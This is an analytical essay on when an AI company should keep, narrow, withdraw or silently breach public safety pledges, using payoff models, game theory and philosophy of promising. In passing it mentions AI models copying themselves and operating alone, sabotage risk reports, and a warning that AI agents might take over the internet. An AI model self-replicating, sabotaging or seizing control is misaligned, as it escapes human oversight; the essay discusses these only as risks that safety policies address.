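# When an AI company should keep, change or avoid a public safety commitment

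## What a public safety commitment is, and the choices a company has

A public safety commitment, or pledge for short, is a company's public statement that it will do something, or refrain from something, for the sake of safety. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, have made many pledges since 2023. They have promised to test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and to publish what they find. Some have promised to guard their models against theft. A few have promised to stop training or releasing a model if its safeguards are not ready. The companies made these pledges voluntarily and, for the most part, can change them.

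### The main pledges since 2023

In July 2023 several AI companies agreed to eight commitments with the Biden administration, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They included promises to have testers attack the companies' models to find faults (red-teaming), to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), to help users recognise AI-generated images and sound, and to report publicly on each significant new model. The promises about particular models covered only systems more powerful overall than the best then available, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

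Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, went further on its own that September with its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a published policy on catastrophic risk. Anthropic (2023) based its safety levels on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms, and placed its models of the time at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2). A model would reach ASL-3, which required stricter security and controls on use, if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate alone. Under the policy's pause pledge, the company would pause training or delay release if its ability to build models grew faster than its ability to meet the safety requirements. To support the pledge, Anthropic promised to run tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly, training effort adjusted for better methods) and at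 least every three months, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to stop.

Governments then asked the rest of the industry for something similar, and sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the signatories, including Amazon, Google, OpenAI, Zhipu AI in China and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025, and to set thresholds above which it would consider a risk intolerable. It also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could bring the risk back below the threshold.

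*Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), a commentary by Williams and Freund from the Centre for the Governance of AI, counts eleven companies besides Anthropic that had adopted frameworks of this kind by early 2026. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists them as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since drawn on the frameworks, so the law now requires some of what companies began doing voluntarily. Anthropic rewrote its RSP as version 3.0 in February 2026, dropping the pause pledge, and had reached version 3.4 by July, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

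### How strong a pledge is

Pledges differ in how much they leave to the company's later judgement. An unconditional promise, where the company says it will do something and attaches no conditions, leaves the least. For example, the Seoul signatories promised to publish a framework by the French summit. The promise had a date, and anyone could check whether the document existed.

An if-then commitment takes effect only when a specified condition is met. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment gives the general form: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the company will delay the model if it needs time to install them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as it stood then, had this structure. OpenAI rated its models' risks as low, medium, high or critical. It would release a model only if the rating after safeguards was medium or below, and continue developing it only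 if that rating was high or below. Anthropic's pause pledge was also an if-then commitment. Such commitments appeal partly because people who disagree about when dangerous capabilities will arrive can accept the same text. Those who think the capabilities will arrive late, or never, expect the commitment to require little more than some testing.

In a stated policy, a company describes how it expects to act but keeps the decision for itself. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of 2024 listed dangerous capability levels and a range of safeguards, but the company would decide case by case which safeguards to apply at each level. If a model reached a level too early, Google would halt work "or implement additional protocols". The Carnegie primer reasonably groups this framework with the OpenAI and Anthropic ones, but it tied capability levels to specific responses much more loosely than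 they did.

The weakest kind of commitment is a goal, which the company says it will try to reach but accepts it may miss. In its announcement of RSP version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals. It said it would openly grade its progress towards them, but that they were not "hard commitments". One goal was to launch "moonshot" research projects on information security. According to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026), the company had launched these projects by April 2026 and replaced the goal with more detailed ones.

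How much a pledge binds a company depends on how precise it is, as well as on its type. In the White House text, the companies promised unconditionally to "work toward" sharing information, but it is hard to say what would break that promise. A precise goal can constrain a company more. Vague commitments are common. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed twelve companies' frameworks, found commitments so vague that outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had kept them.

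A pledge may also have an escape clause, which states when the company may stop following it. Anthropic's first version allowed a loosening only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a rogue state were scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. According to Williams and Freund, the second version widened this to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, which made every commitment in the policy conditional on paper. Few people understood it that way. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, Anthropic had described the RSP as something it was adopting unilaterally and the pause as perhaps its most notable feature. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that it was easy to think Anthropic had bound itself, and that Anthropic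 was responsible for that impression. I expect how betrayed a pledge's audiences (the groups whose trust matters to the company) feel to depend on how strong they believed the pledge was, rather than on its wording.

### What a company gains by promising

A company could do all this safety work without announcing any of it. The best-documented reason to announce it is that a public goal can make a company do work it would otherwise put off. Anthropic hoped the RSP would act as this kind of forcing function. Karnofsky's main example is the set of filters that stop Claude from helping with chemical and biological weapons even when a user tries to trick it. Putting them into service took engineers who run the production systems, staff who deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters had blocked, and partners who sell the models on other platforms. These people had different managers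 and priorities, and the published goal gave them a common one. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have reached the same level of protection without something very like the RSP, though he is unsure that the result was worth the effort. This is an insider's judgement, but his explanation is modest and believable: people work to avoid the embarrassment of missing a standard they have announced, even if the pledge is far from strictly binding.

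Influence on rivals is harder to establish. When Anthropic announced the first RSP, it hoped for a "race to the top" in which developers would compete on safety. By Anthropic's account, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. But METR was promoting the same idea to developers at the time, and governments were drafting proposals, so the RSP was only part of the reason. How pledges lead to law is clearer. Karnofsky observes that policymakers care a great deal about whether a safety practice is feasible, so it is much easier to require something developers already do. A company whose own practice becomes the legal minimum has also paid for compliance before its rivals have.

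Pledges also earn goodwill from officials. The British government's Seoul announcement included statements from executives at Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI alongside those of its ministers. As for customers, the companies that signed the White House text acknowledged that red-teaming matters for "building successful products" and for public confidence. A pledge may also attract recruits, since a researcher who worries about AI risk has a reason to prefer an employer that has promised to limit it. But Anthropic's account of what it wanted from the RSP mentions neither customers nor recruits, and the case for those two gains rests on ordinary commercial reasoning.

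### The five choices

The first option is not to make a commitment. A company can still do the work without promising to, and it can decline one commitment while making others. In 2023, for example, Anthropic left the safeguards for ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it thought definitions written that early would not last.

A company can keep its pledge. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than that one. It published the report for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Using an escape clause also counts as keeping a pledge if the clause's stated condition holds and the company says it is using the clause.

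A company narrows a pledge when it keeps the pledge in force but reduces what it requires. In May 2025, the same month it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic amended a footnote to its ASL-3 security standard. The standard had excluded from its scope only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control, and the amendment extended the exclusion to sophisticated insiders in general. Anthropic called the revision minor and logged it publicly.

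A company withdraws a pledge when it openly announces that the pledge no longer holds, as Anthropic did with the pause pledge in 2026. The remaining choice is silent breach, in which the company acts against the pledge without saying so. Outsiders have trouble identifying a silent breach with confidence. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of published frameworks, still listed Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI as having published none, although all four had signed at Seoul and the deadline for publishing one had passed early that year. The Seoul text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also committed signatories to explain publicly any change in their approach, so a signatory that missed the deadline and gave no explanation committed a silent breach.

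A company can combine these choices. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted a small breach of its commitment: it had finished a round of model evaluations three days later than its three-month interval allowed. In the same update, it narrowed the commitment by lengthening the interval to six months.

### Time inconsistency

Suppose a teacher wants her class to learn the material, so on Monday she announces an exam for Friday. The students study. By Friday morning the studying is done, and holding the exam would only make the students nervous and give her a weekend of marking, so she would rather cancel. Her aims are the same as on Monday, and she has learned nothing new. Economists call this time inconsistency, which means that a promise is worth making now but will not be worth keeping later. But the students can follow the same reasoning, and if they expect her to cancel, they will not study.

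A pledge to pause has the same structure. The company gets much of the benefit early, when staff join, customers sign and officials worry less. The burden comes later, perhaps by years, when a model is ready before its safeguards are. Karnofsky expects that a company which promised mainly to look good will abandon the commitment once it becomes hard to keep, and he does not believe that any frontier company would slow down significantly because of such a policy. Williams and Freund had likewise thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause. People who expect this from the start give the company little credit for promising.

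A different problem arises when a company learns that its pledge was flawed. Karnofsky defends the 2026 rewrite mainly by arguing that the first RSP had design flaws, and that a rigid commitment about a fast-moving technology can tie a company to measures that do little for safety. He has a point, but any company facing a burdensome pledge has a motive to find flaws in it. It helps to ask what the company's people could have foreseen when they made the pledge. In this case the evidence is mixed. Karnofsky did not expect outsiders to treat the RSP as so hard to revise, but he writes that when he was first promoting such policies, he already thought that protecting model weights from state attackers would be unachievable if powerful AI came very soon.

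### Rational for the company, good for everyone else

A choice is rational for a company, as the term is used here, if it serves the company's own aims, which may include safety. Anthropic says it wants to stay at the frontier partly so that it can do safety research. If it means this, a loss of safety sets back its own aims, and it should weigh that loss along with revenue.

The best choice for a company is not always the best one for society. Suppose a company delays a model by six months to finish its safeguards. It loses sales and its lead, while most of the people an accident would have hurt are strangers to it. Unless it cares about those strangers as much as they care about themselves, it will sometimes release a model that the public would have wanted it to hold back. A company might also profit from a pledge that leaves the public worse off, because the pledge persuades legislators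 to put off a law that would have protected people better. Keeping a costly pledge doesn't always serve the public either, since a less careful rival may release an equally dangerous model in the meantime.

The Carnegie Endowment primer favours if-then commitments but does not expect voluntary ones to stop companies "from racing toward large commercial opportunities". Its author wants regulators to hold developers to stricter rules than they would choose for themselves. Similarly, the White House in 2023 called the voluntary commitments only a first step towards binding obligations.

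## Comparing the payoffs of keeping, withdrawing and breaching

Suppose a company has promised not to release a model until certain safeguards are in place. The model is ready, but the safeguards will take several more months. The company can keep its pledge, withdraw it or breach it silently. It could also narrow the pledge, which would shorten the delay but lose some trust. To choose sensibly, it needs to measure the losses from each option on the same scale.

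### What each choice costs

Keeping the pledge costs the company C, the profit it would have made in those months plus the value of its lost lead. For a frontier developer, C can be large because customers pay for the newest models. According to *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026), Anthropic told prospective shareholders that new models drive its revenue and that staying at the frontier means a continuous run of overlapping releases.

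A silent breach avoids C but risks the company's reputation. Let p be the chance that outsiders notice the breach, and L the present value of the profit, not sales, that the company would lose through lost trust if they do. The expected cost is p × L. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). If he is right, some customers choose Anthropic because they trust it, and L includes the profit from those customers.

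A company that openly withdraws a commitment loses s × L, where s is the share of trust it loses by admitting that it has changed its mind. p is not included because everyone hears the announcement. But s may be well below 1, since some people will respect the company's honesty or accept its reasons.

- Keep the pledge: C
- Withdraw it openly: s × L
- Breach it silently: p × L

A silent breach has a higher expected payoff than keeping the pledge when p is below C/L, and a higher one than withdrawing when p is below s. The second comparison doesn't involve L, so however valuable trust is, the choice between admitting the change and hiding it depends on how likely outsiders are to find out and how much they forgive.

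The comparison should also include legal costs. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic warned investors that people could sue it over harm its models cause. Let F be the fines and damages a company expects to pay if outsiders discover its breach, and let G be the legal cost of withdrawing openly, such as compensation to a customer whose contract contained the promise.

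The other is the harm an early release does to people the company cares about. B is this harm measured in money, weighted by how much the company cares about it. Silent breach now costs p × (L + F) + B, and withdrawal costs s × L + G + B. B is the same in both because the company releases the model without its safeguards either way. So a company that cares about harm has more reason to keep its pledge, but no extra reason to be open about abandoning it.

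B should include only the harm that waiting would prevent, and that amount depends on what rivals do. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs racing towards systems that outperform human experts. In the model, when one lab slows to the pace that would be best for all of them together, its rivals slow only part of the way, and total risk falls much less than it would under a rule that binds every lab.

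### A worked example

The company and figures in this example are invented. Waiting for the safeguards would cost the company $2,000m. Its reputation for keeping promises is worth $400m a year in profit, starting next year. Its discount factor is 0.9, meaning that $1 gained next year is worth $0.90 today. Next year's $400m is worth $360m now, the following year's $324m, and so on. The total, L, is $400m × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = $3,600m.

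*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8bn and its adjusted operating margin at 11%. That implies an adjusted operating profit of about $1.85bn, slightly less than the hypothetical delay would cost.

If the company considers only money and reputation, silent breach is cheaper than keeping the pledge when p is below 0.56, which is 2,000 divided by 3,600. If withdrawal would lose it 40% of the trust (s = 0.4), withdrawing costs $1,440m, and silent breach is cheaper than withdrawal when p is below 0.4. In this case the company never keeps its pledge, because withdrawing always costs $560m less. Keeping would be the cheapest choice only if p and s were both above 0.56.

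Now suppose discovery of the breach would bring $500m in fines and damages, open withdrawal would have no legal cost, and the company values the harm from an early release at $1,000m. The cost of withdrawal rises to $2,440m, which is more than the cost of waiting. Silent breach costs $1,000m plus $4,100m × p, so it costs less than waiting only when p is below about 0.24. With this moderate concern for other people, the company's best choice is to keep the pledge unless it is fairly confident that it can keep a breach secret.

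An estimate of p that covers only the weeks after the release will be too low, because the secret could come out in any later year. If there is a 15% chance each year that someone finds out, the chance of discovery within five years is 56%. Later discovery does less damage in today's money, but it still adds to the expected cost. If any discovery comes at the end of a year and the loss of trust starts the year after, the expected reputational cost is about $2,070m, slightly more than the cost of waiting.

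### When the company expects the race to end soon

L is sensitive to how far ahead the company looks and how long people stay angry. In each row below, the cost of waiting is still $2,000m, and the legal cost and the harm are still zero.

| Assumption | L ($m) | Cost of withdrawal with s = 0.4 ($m) | Silent breach beats keeping when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 3,600 | 1,440 | p is below 0.56 |
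| Discount factor of 0.6 | 600 | 240 | always |
| Trust recovers after two years | 684 | 274 | always |
| Value of trust grows 5% a year | 6,545 | 2,618 | p is below 0.31 |

A company can have a discount factor of 0.6 without being impatient. Suppose it discounts next year's money by a factor of 0.9, as before, and believes there is a one-in-three chance each year that the AI race will end. Trust may then stop mattering, because a winner may no longer need anyone's good opinion and a loser may have no business left. The company therefore multiplies next year's $400m by 0.9 for the wait and by two-thirds for the chance that trust still matters, which gives a combined factor of 0.6. That puts L at $600m, so the company would rather break its promise openly than spend $2,000m keeping it.

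Less extreme beliefs lead to the same result. L exceeds $2,000m only if the discount factor is above 0.83. A 7.5% chance each year that trust stops mattering is enough to lower a discount factor of 0.9 below that threshold. Reputation alone then cannot justify the delay, even if outsiders are certain to notice a breach.

The prize for winning the race may also raise C. In Gan's model, three labs take 18 months to get from automated coding to systems that surpass human scientists in every field, though taking 69 months would be best for them jointly. At racing speed, one more month of delay would lower cumulative hazard (the danger added up over the whole period) by 0.083. If only impatience and disregard for the other labs' losses drove a lab to race, it would accept another month's delay if that lowered the hazard by at least 0.0075. Gan attributes the gap between the two figures to the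 commercial prize for arriving first. This explanation rests on an assumption, since Gan chose the strength of the contest to make the labs race at the assumed speed. But a company that believes in such a prize will see even a short delay as a large loss.

Even a company that heavily discounts the future should not automatically prefer silent breach to withdrawal. With no legal costs, silent breach is better only if p is below 0.4, whatever the horizon. A $500m fine lowers that threshold to 0.35 with the original L of $3,600m and to 0.22 when L is $600m, because the fine matters more when there is less trust to lose. This assumes the fine comes quickly, since such a company would also discount a distant court case.

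Anthropic's statements and contracts suggest both short and long time horizons. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that in September 2026 Amodei warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet. thezvi interprets the company's share-sale filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to rivals unless its models help build their own successors. Yet Anthropic has also agreed to spend at least $110bn with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, which gives it a reason to keep its customers until 2036.

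A company can consistently plan for both a world where trust stops mattering after two years and one where it matters indefinitely. If the invented company gives the two even odds, L is the average of $684m and $3,600m, or $2,142m. That is just above the cost of waiting, but silent breach still beats keeping the commitment unless p is above 0.93, and withdrawal costs only $857m.

A manager who plans to leave next year might not care what customers think of the company in five years. *Kreps (1990)* (2016), a summary of work by the economist David Kreps, credits him with separating a reputation from the person who earned it, so that it can outlast their departure. If owners can sell the company along with its name, a breach that buyers know about lowers the price today, and a departing founder who owns shares loses money. A secret breach doesn't lower the price until someone discovers it.

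### Why anyone believes a promise

The comparison so far covers only what happens from the day the delay becomes expensive. The teacher who cancels her exam reasons the same way. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) analyses this kind of time inconsistency in government policy. One of its examples is a flood plain where a government would prefer that nobody built houses. People build there anyway because they know that once the houses exist, the government's best option will be to protect them with dams.

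In the two-period version of Kydland and Prescott's argument, people make first-period choices based on the policy they expect in the second. By the second period those choices have been made, so a government that picks the best policy from then on ignores how the expected policy affected them. It gets the best overall result only if that effect was zero or did not matter. Kydland and Prescott stress that a government can miss the best result without being short-sighted. It may weigh every future consequence correctly and still do worse than a government that could bind itself.

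A company that sells to the same customers every year faces later punishment for breaking a promise, unlike the flood-plain government, which faces none for giving in. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) work out when the threat of that punishment is enough to keep the company honest. They assume that no courts enforce promises and that managers place no value on honesty for its own sake. Customers cannot check a product's quality before buying it, but if the firm cheats one of them, the rest find out and never trust it again, so p is 1 in the terms used here. The firm keeps its promise only if the present value of the future profit it would lose exceeds the one-time gain from cheating.

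Perfect communication among customers does not guarantee this. If competition has pushed the price down to the cost of making a good product, an honest firm earns no profit, so it has nothing to lose by cheating. Customers have to pay more than the competitive price to give it a reason to be honest. Klein and Leffler call the extra amount "protection money". The same reasoning suggests that a price war among AI developers would weaken their pledges. Klein and Leffler also note that a firm expecting demand to grow needs a smaller premium, because it has more future business at stake. In the table above, 5% annual growth in the value of trust is enough to make withdrawing worse for the company than waiting.

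Klein and Leffler also treat assets that a firm cannot resell, including long-term contracts with suppliers, as a kind of collateral. Anthropic's agreement with Amazon might serve this purpose, because Anthropic would still have to pay for the computing if a breach drove customers away. But the collateral is weaker if other AI companies would readily rent the spare capacity.

If everyone knows when the last sale will take place, the firm will cheat on that day because it has no future business to lose, and customers who expect this won't pay for quality. But then the firm has nothing to lose on the day before either, because customers will distrust it on the last day whatever it does. The same reasoning applies to each earlier day, so no promise is worth anything, even at the beginning. Economists call a version of this the chain-store paradox, after Reinhard Selten's example of a chain that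 faces one possible rival in each of many towns. The chain would like to start a price war in the first few towns to scare off later rivals, but it will have no reason to fight in the last town, and so none in the second-last, and so on back to the first.

In 1982, two pairs of economists found that a little uncertainty makes a reputation worth protecting. In Kreps and Wilson's *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, rivals think there is a small chance that the chain enjoys fighting. An ordinary chain then has a reason to fight too, because giving way even once would reveal that it doesn't enjoy fighting and encourage every later rival to enter. Suppose a rival gains half a unit if the chain gives way and loses half a unit if it fights. With a one-in-ten chance that the chain enjoys fighting, an ordinary chain will fight any rival that enters while more than four towns remain, and with a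 one-in-a-thousand chance, it will do so while more than ten remain.

In the AI case, people deciding whether to trust a company take the place of the rivals. They cannot tell a company that would always keep its safety pledges from one that keeps them only when it benefits. The second has a reason to copy the first while many future occasions remain, so a good record may be weak evidence of what the company will do near the end. However, the model probably overstates how much a single lapse damages a reputation. Kreps and Wilson assume that rivals take one failure to fight as proof of weakness and never change their minds, and they admit that this assumption is somewhat arbitrary. Few people would draw such a conclusion from Anthropic finishing its evaluations three days late in 2024.

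Patience matters in this model as well. If the chain earns *a* units in every town where a rival stays away, and fighting costs one unit, Kreps and Wilson find that reputation collapses at a discount factor below 1/(*a* + 1). The invented AI company would spend $2,000m to protect $400m a year, so *a* is 0.2 and the cut-off is 0.83, the same as the one found earlier. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, start from a slightly different doubt, that the firm might be following a fixed rule of always fighting or always giving way. They similarly find that a reputation is worth more, and a firm will pay more to get it, when the horizon is longer and the discount factor higher.

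A company that expects the AI race to end soon still doesn't know the date, and neither do its customers. Klein and Leffler point out that the backward reasoning works only if the last period is known. If people know only that the end will come at some point, the prospect of future business can still keep a firm honest. A discount factor of 0.6 therefore describes the situation better than a complete collapse of trust, though the invented company would break its pledge under either assumption.

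### What the comparison leaves out

Estimating p and L properly means estimating them separately for each audience, because audiences differ in how likely they are to notice a breach and how much the company would lose if they did. Suppose $2,700m of the invented company's L comes from customers and $900m from staff. Customers have a 20% chance of noticing a silent breach, but the staff, who built the model, have a 90% chance. The expected loss is $540m from customers plus $810m from staff, or $1,350m. A manager who applied the customers' 20% to everyone would estimate only $720m. In practice the chances are also linked, because an employee who notices can tell a customer.

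A company's reputation also depends partly on its rivals. Boston 25 News quotes a warning in Anthropic's filing that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation. This weakens a company's incentive to keep a pledge, because a rival's accident could destroy the trust that keeping the pledge was meant to protect, and rivals would bear some of the damage from the company's own breach.

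Catastrophe is different because there may be no later period in which anyone can punish the company. The company would then escape the reputational penalty but lose everything it owns. CBS News reports that investors expect Anthropic to be worth more than $1 trillion. For a company worth $1 trillion, an extra one-in-a-thousand chance of total ruin costs its owners an expected $1,000m. That equals the invented company's entire allowance for harm, and it doesn't include anyone else's losses.

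Self-interest can therefore produce some restraint. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that care only about profit and face a disaster that would permanently end it for both. The danger arises when the more advanced firm's capabilities get ahead of safety research. Both firms race when the danger is low enough, but they limit how far they race when it is high enough. Firms are more inclined to slow down if they are more patient or give some weight to losses outside the company. But restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress for a while, since a firm that speeds up can build a lead before its rival responds. In both this model and Gan's, each firm counts only its own stake in avoiding disaster, so it takes more risk than would be best for the firms jointly.

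The largest weakness is that the inputs are guesses. Wang and Soni report that Anthropic told investors it believes the market will reward reliable and trustworthy AI, but that the returns on its safety investments are unclear. Academic models do not provide estimates either. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) assumes that an AI model's provider suffers no direct reputational loss, which amounts to setting its L at zero. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) lists reputation among the features of real races that its short, simplified race omits.

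A company can sometimes manage without precise estimates of p and s. With the original numbers, it only has to decide whether p is above or below 0.4 and whether s is above or below 0.56. If a hundred employees know about a breach and any of them could talk to a journalist, the company doesn't need a careful estimate to conclude that p is above 0.4. But 0.35 and 0.45 are hard to tell apart, and the people who want to release the model have a motive to pick the lower number.

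## Whether it can be rational to keep a promise that has become the worse option

If only money and reputation count, the invented company with the delayed model should withdraw its pledge, because withdrawing it costs $560m less than keeping it. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent in that position should keep its word anyway.

### The toxin and the desert

Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, imagines a billionaire who offers you a toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you $1m tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner will check your intention. You don't have to drink the toxin to get the money.

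The money is harder to get than it looks, because by tomorrow afternoon you will have no reason to drink the toxin and a good reason not to. If you plan to change your mind after midnight, you don't intend to drink it, and the scanner will detect that. You can't give yourself a reason to drink by hiring a hitman to kill you if you don't, because the billionaire's contract forbids such arrangements. Kavka concludes that people cannot intend to do something just because they would profit from intending it. Their intentions depend on their reasons for acting, much as their beliefs depend on their evidence.

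Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a similar problem without the scanner. Your car breaks down in a desert at midnight, and you stop the only other driver. You can't pay him now, so you promise him a large reward if he takes you home. But you can't lie convincingly, and you never do anything that you believe will be worse for you. Paying him once you are home would be worse for you, so you know you wouldn't do it. He can tell, and you spend the night in the desert. Deciding to keep the promise would get you home, but Parfit argues that you can't decide to do something you know you will not do.

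Both stories assume that other people judge intentions perfectly. Wapner (2024) reworks the toxin puzzle with a fallible lie detector and puts the accuracy of current detectors at 70–80%, both for recognising the truth and for catching lies. Suppose outsiders judge companies about that well, and a pledge is worth $3,000m to a company if they believe it but costs $2,000m to keep. At 80% accuracy, a sincere company can expect to gain $800m (0.8 × $1,000m) and an insincere one $600m (0.2 × $3,000m). At 70%, the sincere company can expect $700m and the insincere one $900m. The case for sincerity therefore depends heavily on how well outsiders can recognise it, although these sums leave out any punishment for breaking the pledge.

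### Judging the whole plan

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) adapts a story from David Hume about two farmers. One farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week later, and both would do better if they helped each other harvest. But the first farmer is about to sell up and retire to Florida, so he has no reputation to protect, and he doesn't care about his neighbour. Once she has helped him, helping her would take effort and gain him nothing. She can see this, so she refuses to help him, and they both harvest alone.

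Gauthier thinks the farmer has misunderstood his own reasons. The farmer would most like to give a sincere assurance and then leave for Florida, but he can't plan to do both, because giving a sincere assurance includes intending to keep it. The best full plan open to him is to promise help and then give it. So Gauthier argues that it is rational for him to help, even though by then leaving would be better for him. Gauthier judges a way of making decisions by the opportunities it opens up as well as the acts it leads to.

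Gauthier would therefore drink the toxin. Suppose you could earn the billionaire's $1m by spending the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in your mouth that would deliver the toxin in the morning. Most people would accept a bad night and a day's illness for that much money. Gauthier argues that it must then be rational to make up your mind to drink, which earns the same money without the bad night. His opponents agree that making up your mind would be worth it if you could do it, but they point out that you would still have a choice in the morning, unlike the person on the couch.

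Gauthier had earlier used the term "constrained maximiser" for an agent who reasons in roughly this way. Such an agent gives up the gains from cheating when it expects the others to do the same, but it is not committed to making sacrifices alone. *Practical Rationality and Preference*, a collection of essays for Gauthier, opens with an example about parents who buy larger cars to protect their children from other people's large cars. They would be better off if they could all commit to small ones. A constrained maximiser would buy a small car if it could rely on the other parents to do so, but not otherwise. Similarly, an AI company that reasoned this way would keep an agreement with other AI companies to slow down if it expected them to keep it too. It would not slow down alone unless somebody else, such as its customers or staff, gave it enough in return.

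Edward McClennen defended a related idea, resolute choice, in 1990. In this debate, a "sophisticated" chooser predicts what they will want later and rejects any plan they would then abandon. A resolute chooser instead adopts the best plan and carries it out if events turn out as the plan assumed. A resolute hitchhiker therefore gets the ride home and then pays the driver.

### Gauthier's limit

Gauthier thinks people need not keep every sincere promise. Suppose you promise to meet someone tomorrow come what may, forgetting that you need the time to prepare for an important interview. Keeping the promise would leave you worse off than if you had promised nothing, so Gauthier calls it foolish and would let you break it. But suppose you offer $100 for something worth that much to you, and then realise the seller would have taken $50. Gauthier thinks you should still pay the $100, because doing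 so leaves you no worse off than if you had made no offer.

Gauthier compares keeping the promise with never having made it. Suppose the invented company's pledge has already brought it $3,000m from people who believed it. Keeping the pledge would leave the company $1,000m better off than if it had never promised, so Gauthier would have it wait for the safeguards, even though withdrawing would leave it with $560m more. If the delay turned out to cost $4,000m, he would let the company drop the pledge. A manager who looks only at the future ignores the $3,000m, since the company has that money whatever it does next.

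This limit rules out some valuable promises. In one of Gauthier's examples, exchanging help gives the farmer an 80% chance of a payoff of 8 and a 20% chance of nothing, while working alone gets him 5. The exchange would get him 6.4 on average, so he would like to promise. But if he is unlucky, keeping the promise will leave him worse off than if he had never made it, so he will break it. His neighbour gets 9 without any deal, 10 if he returns her help and nothing if he doesn't. A promise that he will keep only when he is lucky would get her 8 on average, so she turns it down. A pledge to pause involves a similar gamble, because the company can't know how long the pause will last or what rivals will do during it.

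Gauthier's partial solution is to judge general policies instead of single promises. A firm might have a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts its prices. Retaliating may lose money on a particular occasion, but it can still be rational if the firm is better off than it would have been without the policy. An AI company could likewise keep one very expensive pledge because its general practice of keeping pledges has served it well. But Gauthier does not think a rational agent would carry out an "apocalyptic" threat, one that would do the agent more harm than all the good the policy has done or will do. By the same reasoning, a rational company would not keep a pledge that would ruin it.

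### Acting on the reasons you have now

Parfit accepts that it can be rational to become trustworthy, but denies that this makes every trustworthy act rational. He imagines a robber who threatens to shoot your children unless you open your safe. It is rational for you to take a drug that makes you temporarily insane, so that threats no longer work on you. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) adds that while drugged you burn your manuscripts because you want to preserve them. The robber saw you take the drug, so burning them does nothing to convince him. Parfit thinks burning them is plainly irrational, even though it was rational to get into the state that made you do it.

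Parfit also objects that a belief can be useful without being true. A demon might reward you for believing that only people called Bertie who wear pink bow ties act rationally, but the reward wouldn't make the belief true. Parfit finished this paper in 1994 and was replying to Gauthier's earlier work, but his objection also applies to *Assure and Threaten*, where Gauthier still infers that an act is rational from the usefulness of the reasoning behind it. Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, likewise argues that a rational intention to drink the toxin does not make drinking it rational. Gauthier answers that actions differ from beliefs. A useful belief can still be false, but he sees no similar standard for judging an act apart from how well the agent's way of deciding serves its aims.

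For a company that has not yet promised anything, the disagreement matters less than it seems to, because both philosophers would advise it to become trustworthy if other people could tell whether it was. They disagree only about what it should do once keeping the promise has become the worse option. Even then, Parfit allows that Gauthier's argument may apply if the agent is negotiating a new agreement at the time. AI companies are nearly always recruiting staff and signing customers, so trustworthiness usually still benefits them when an old pledge falls due. Parfit's objection has more force against keeping a pledge that the company could break secretly, or one that falls due just before the race ends.

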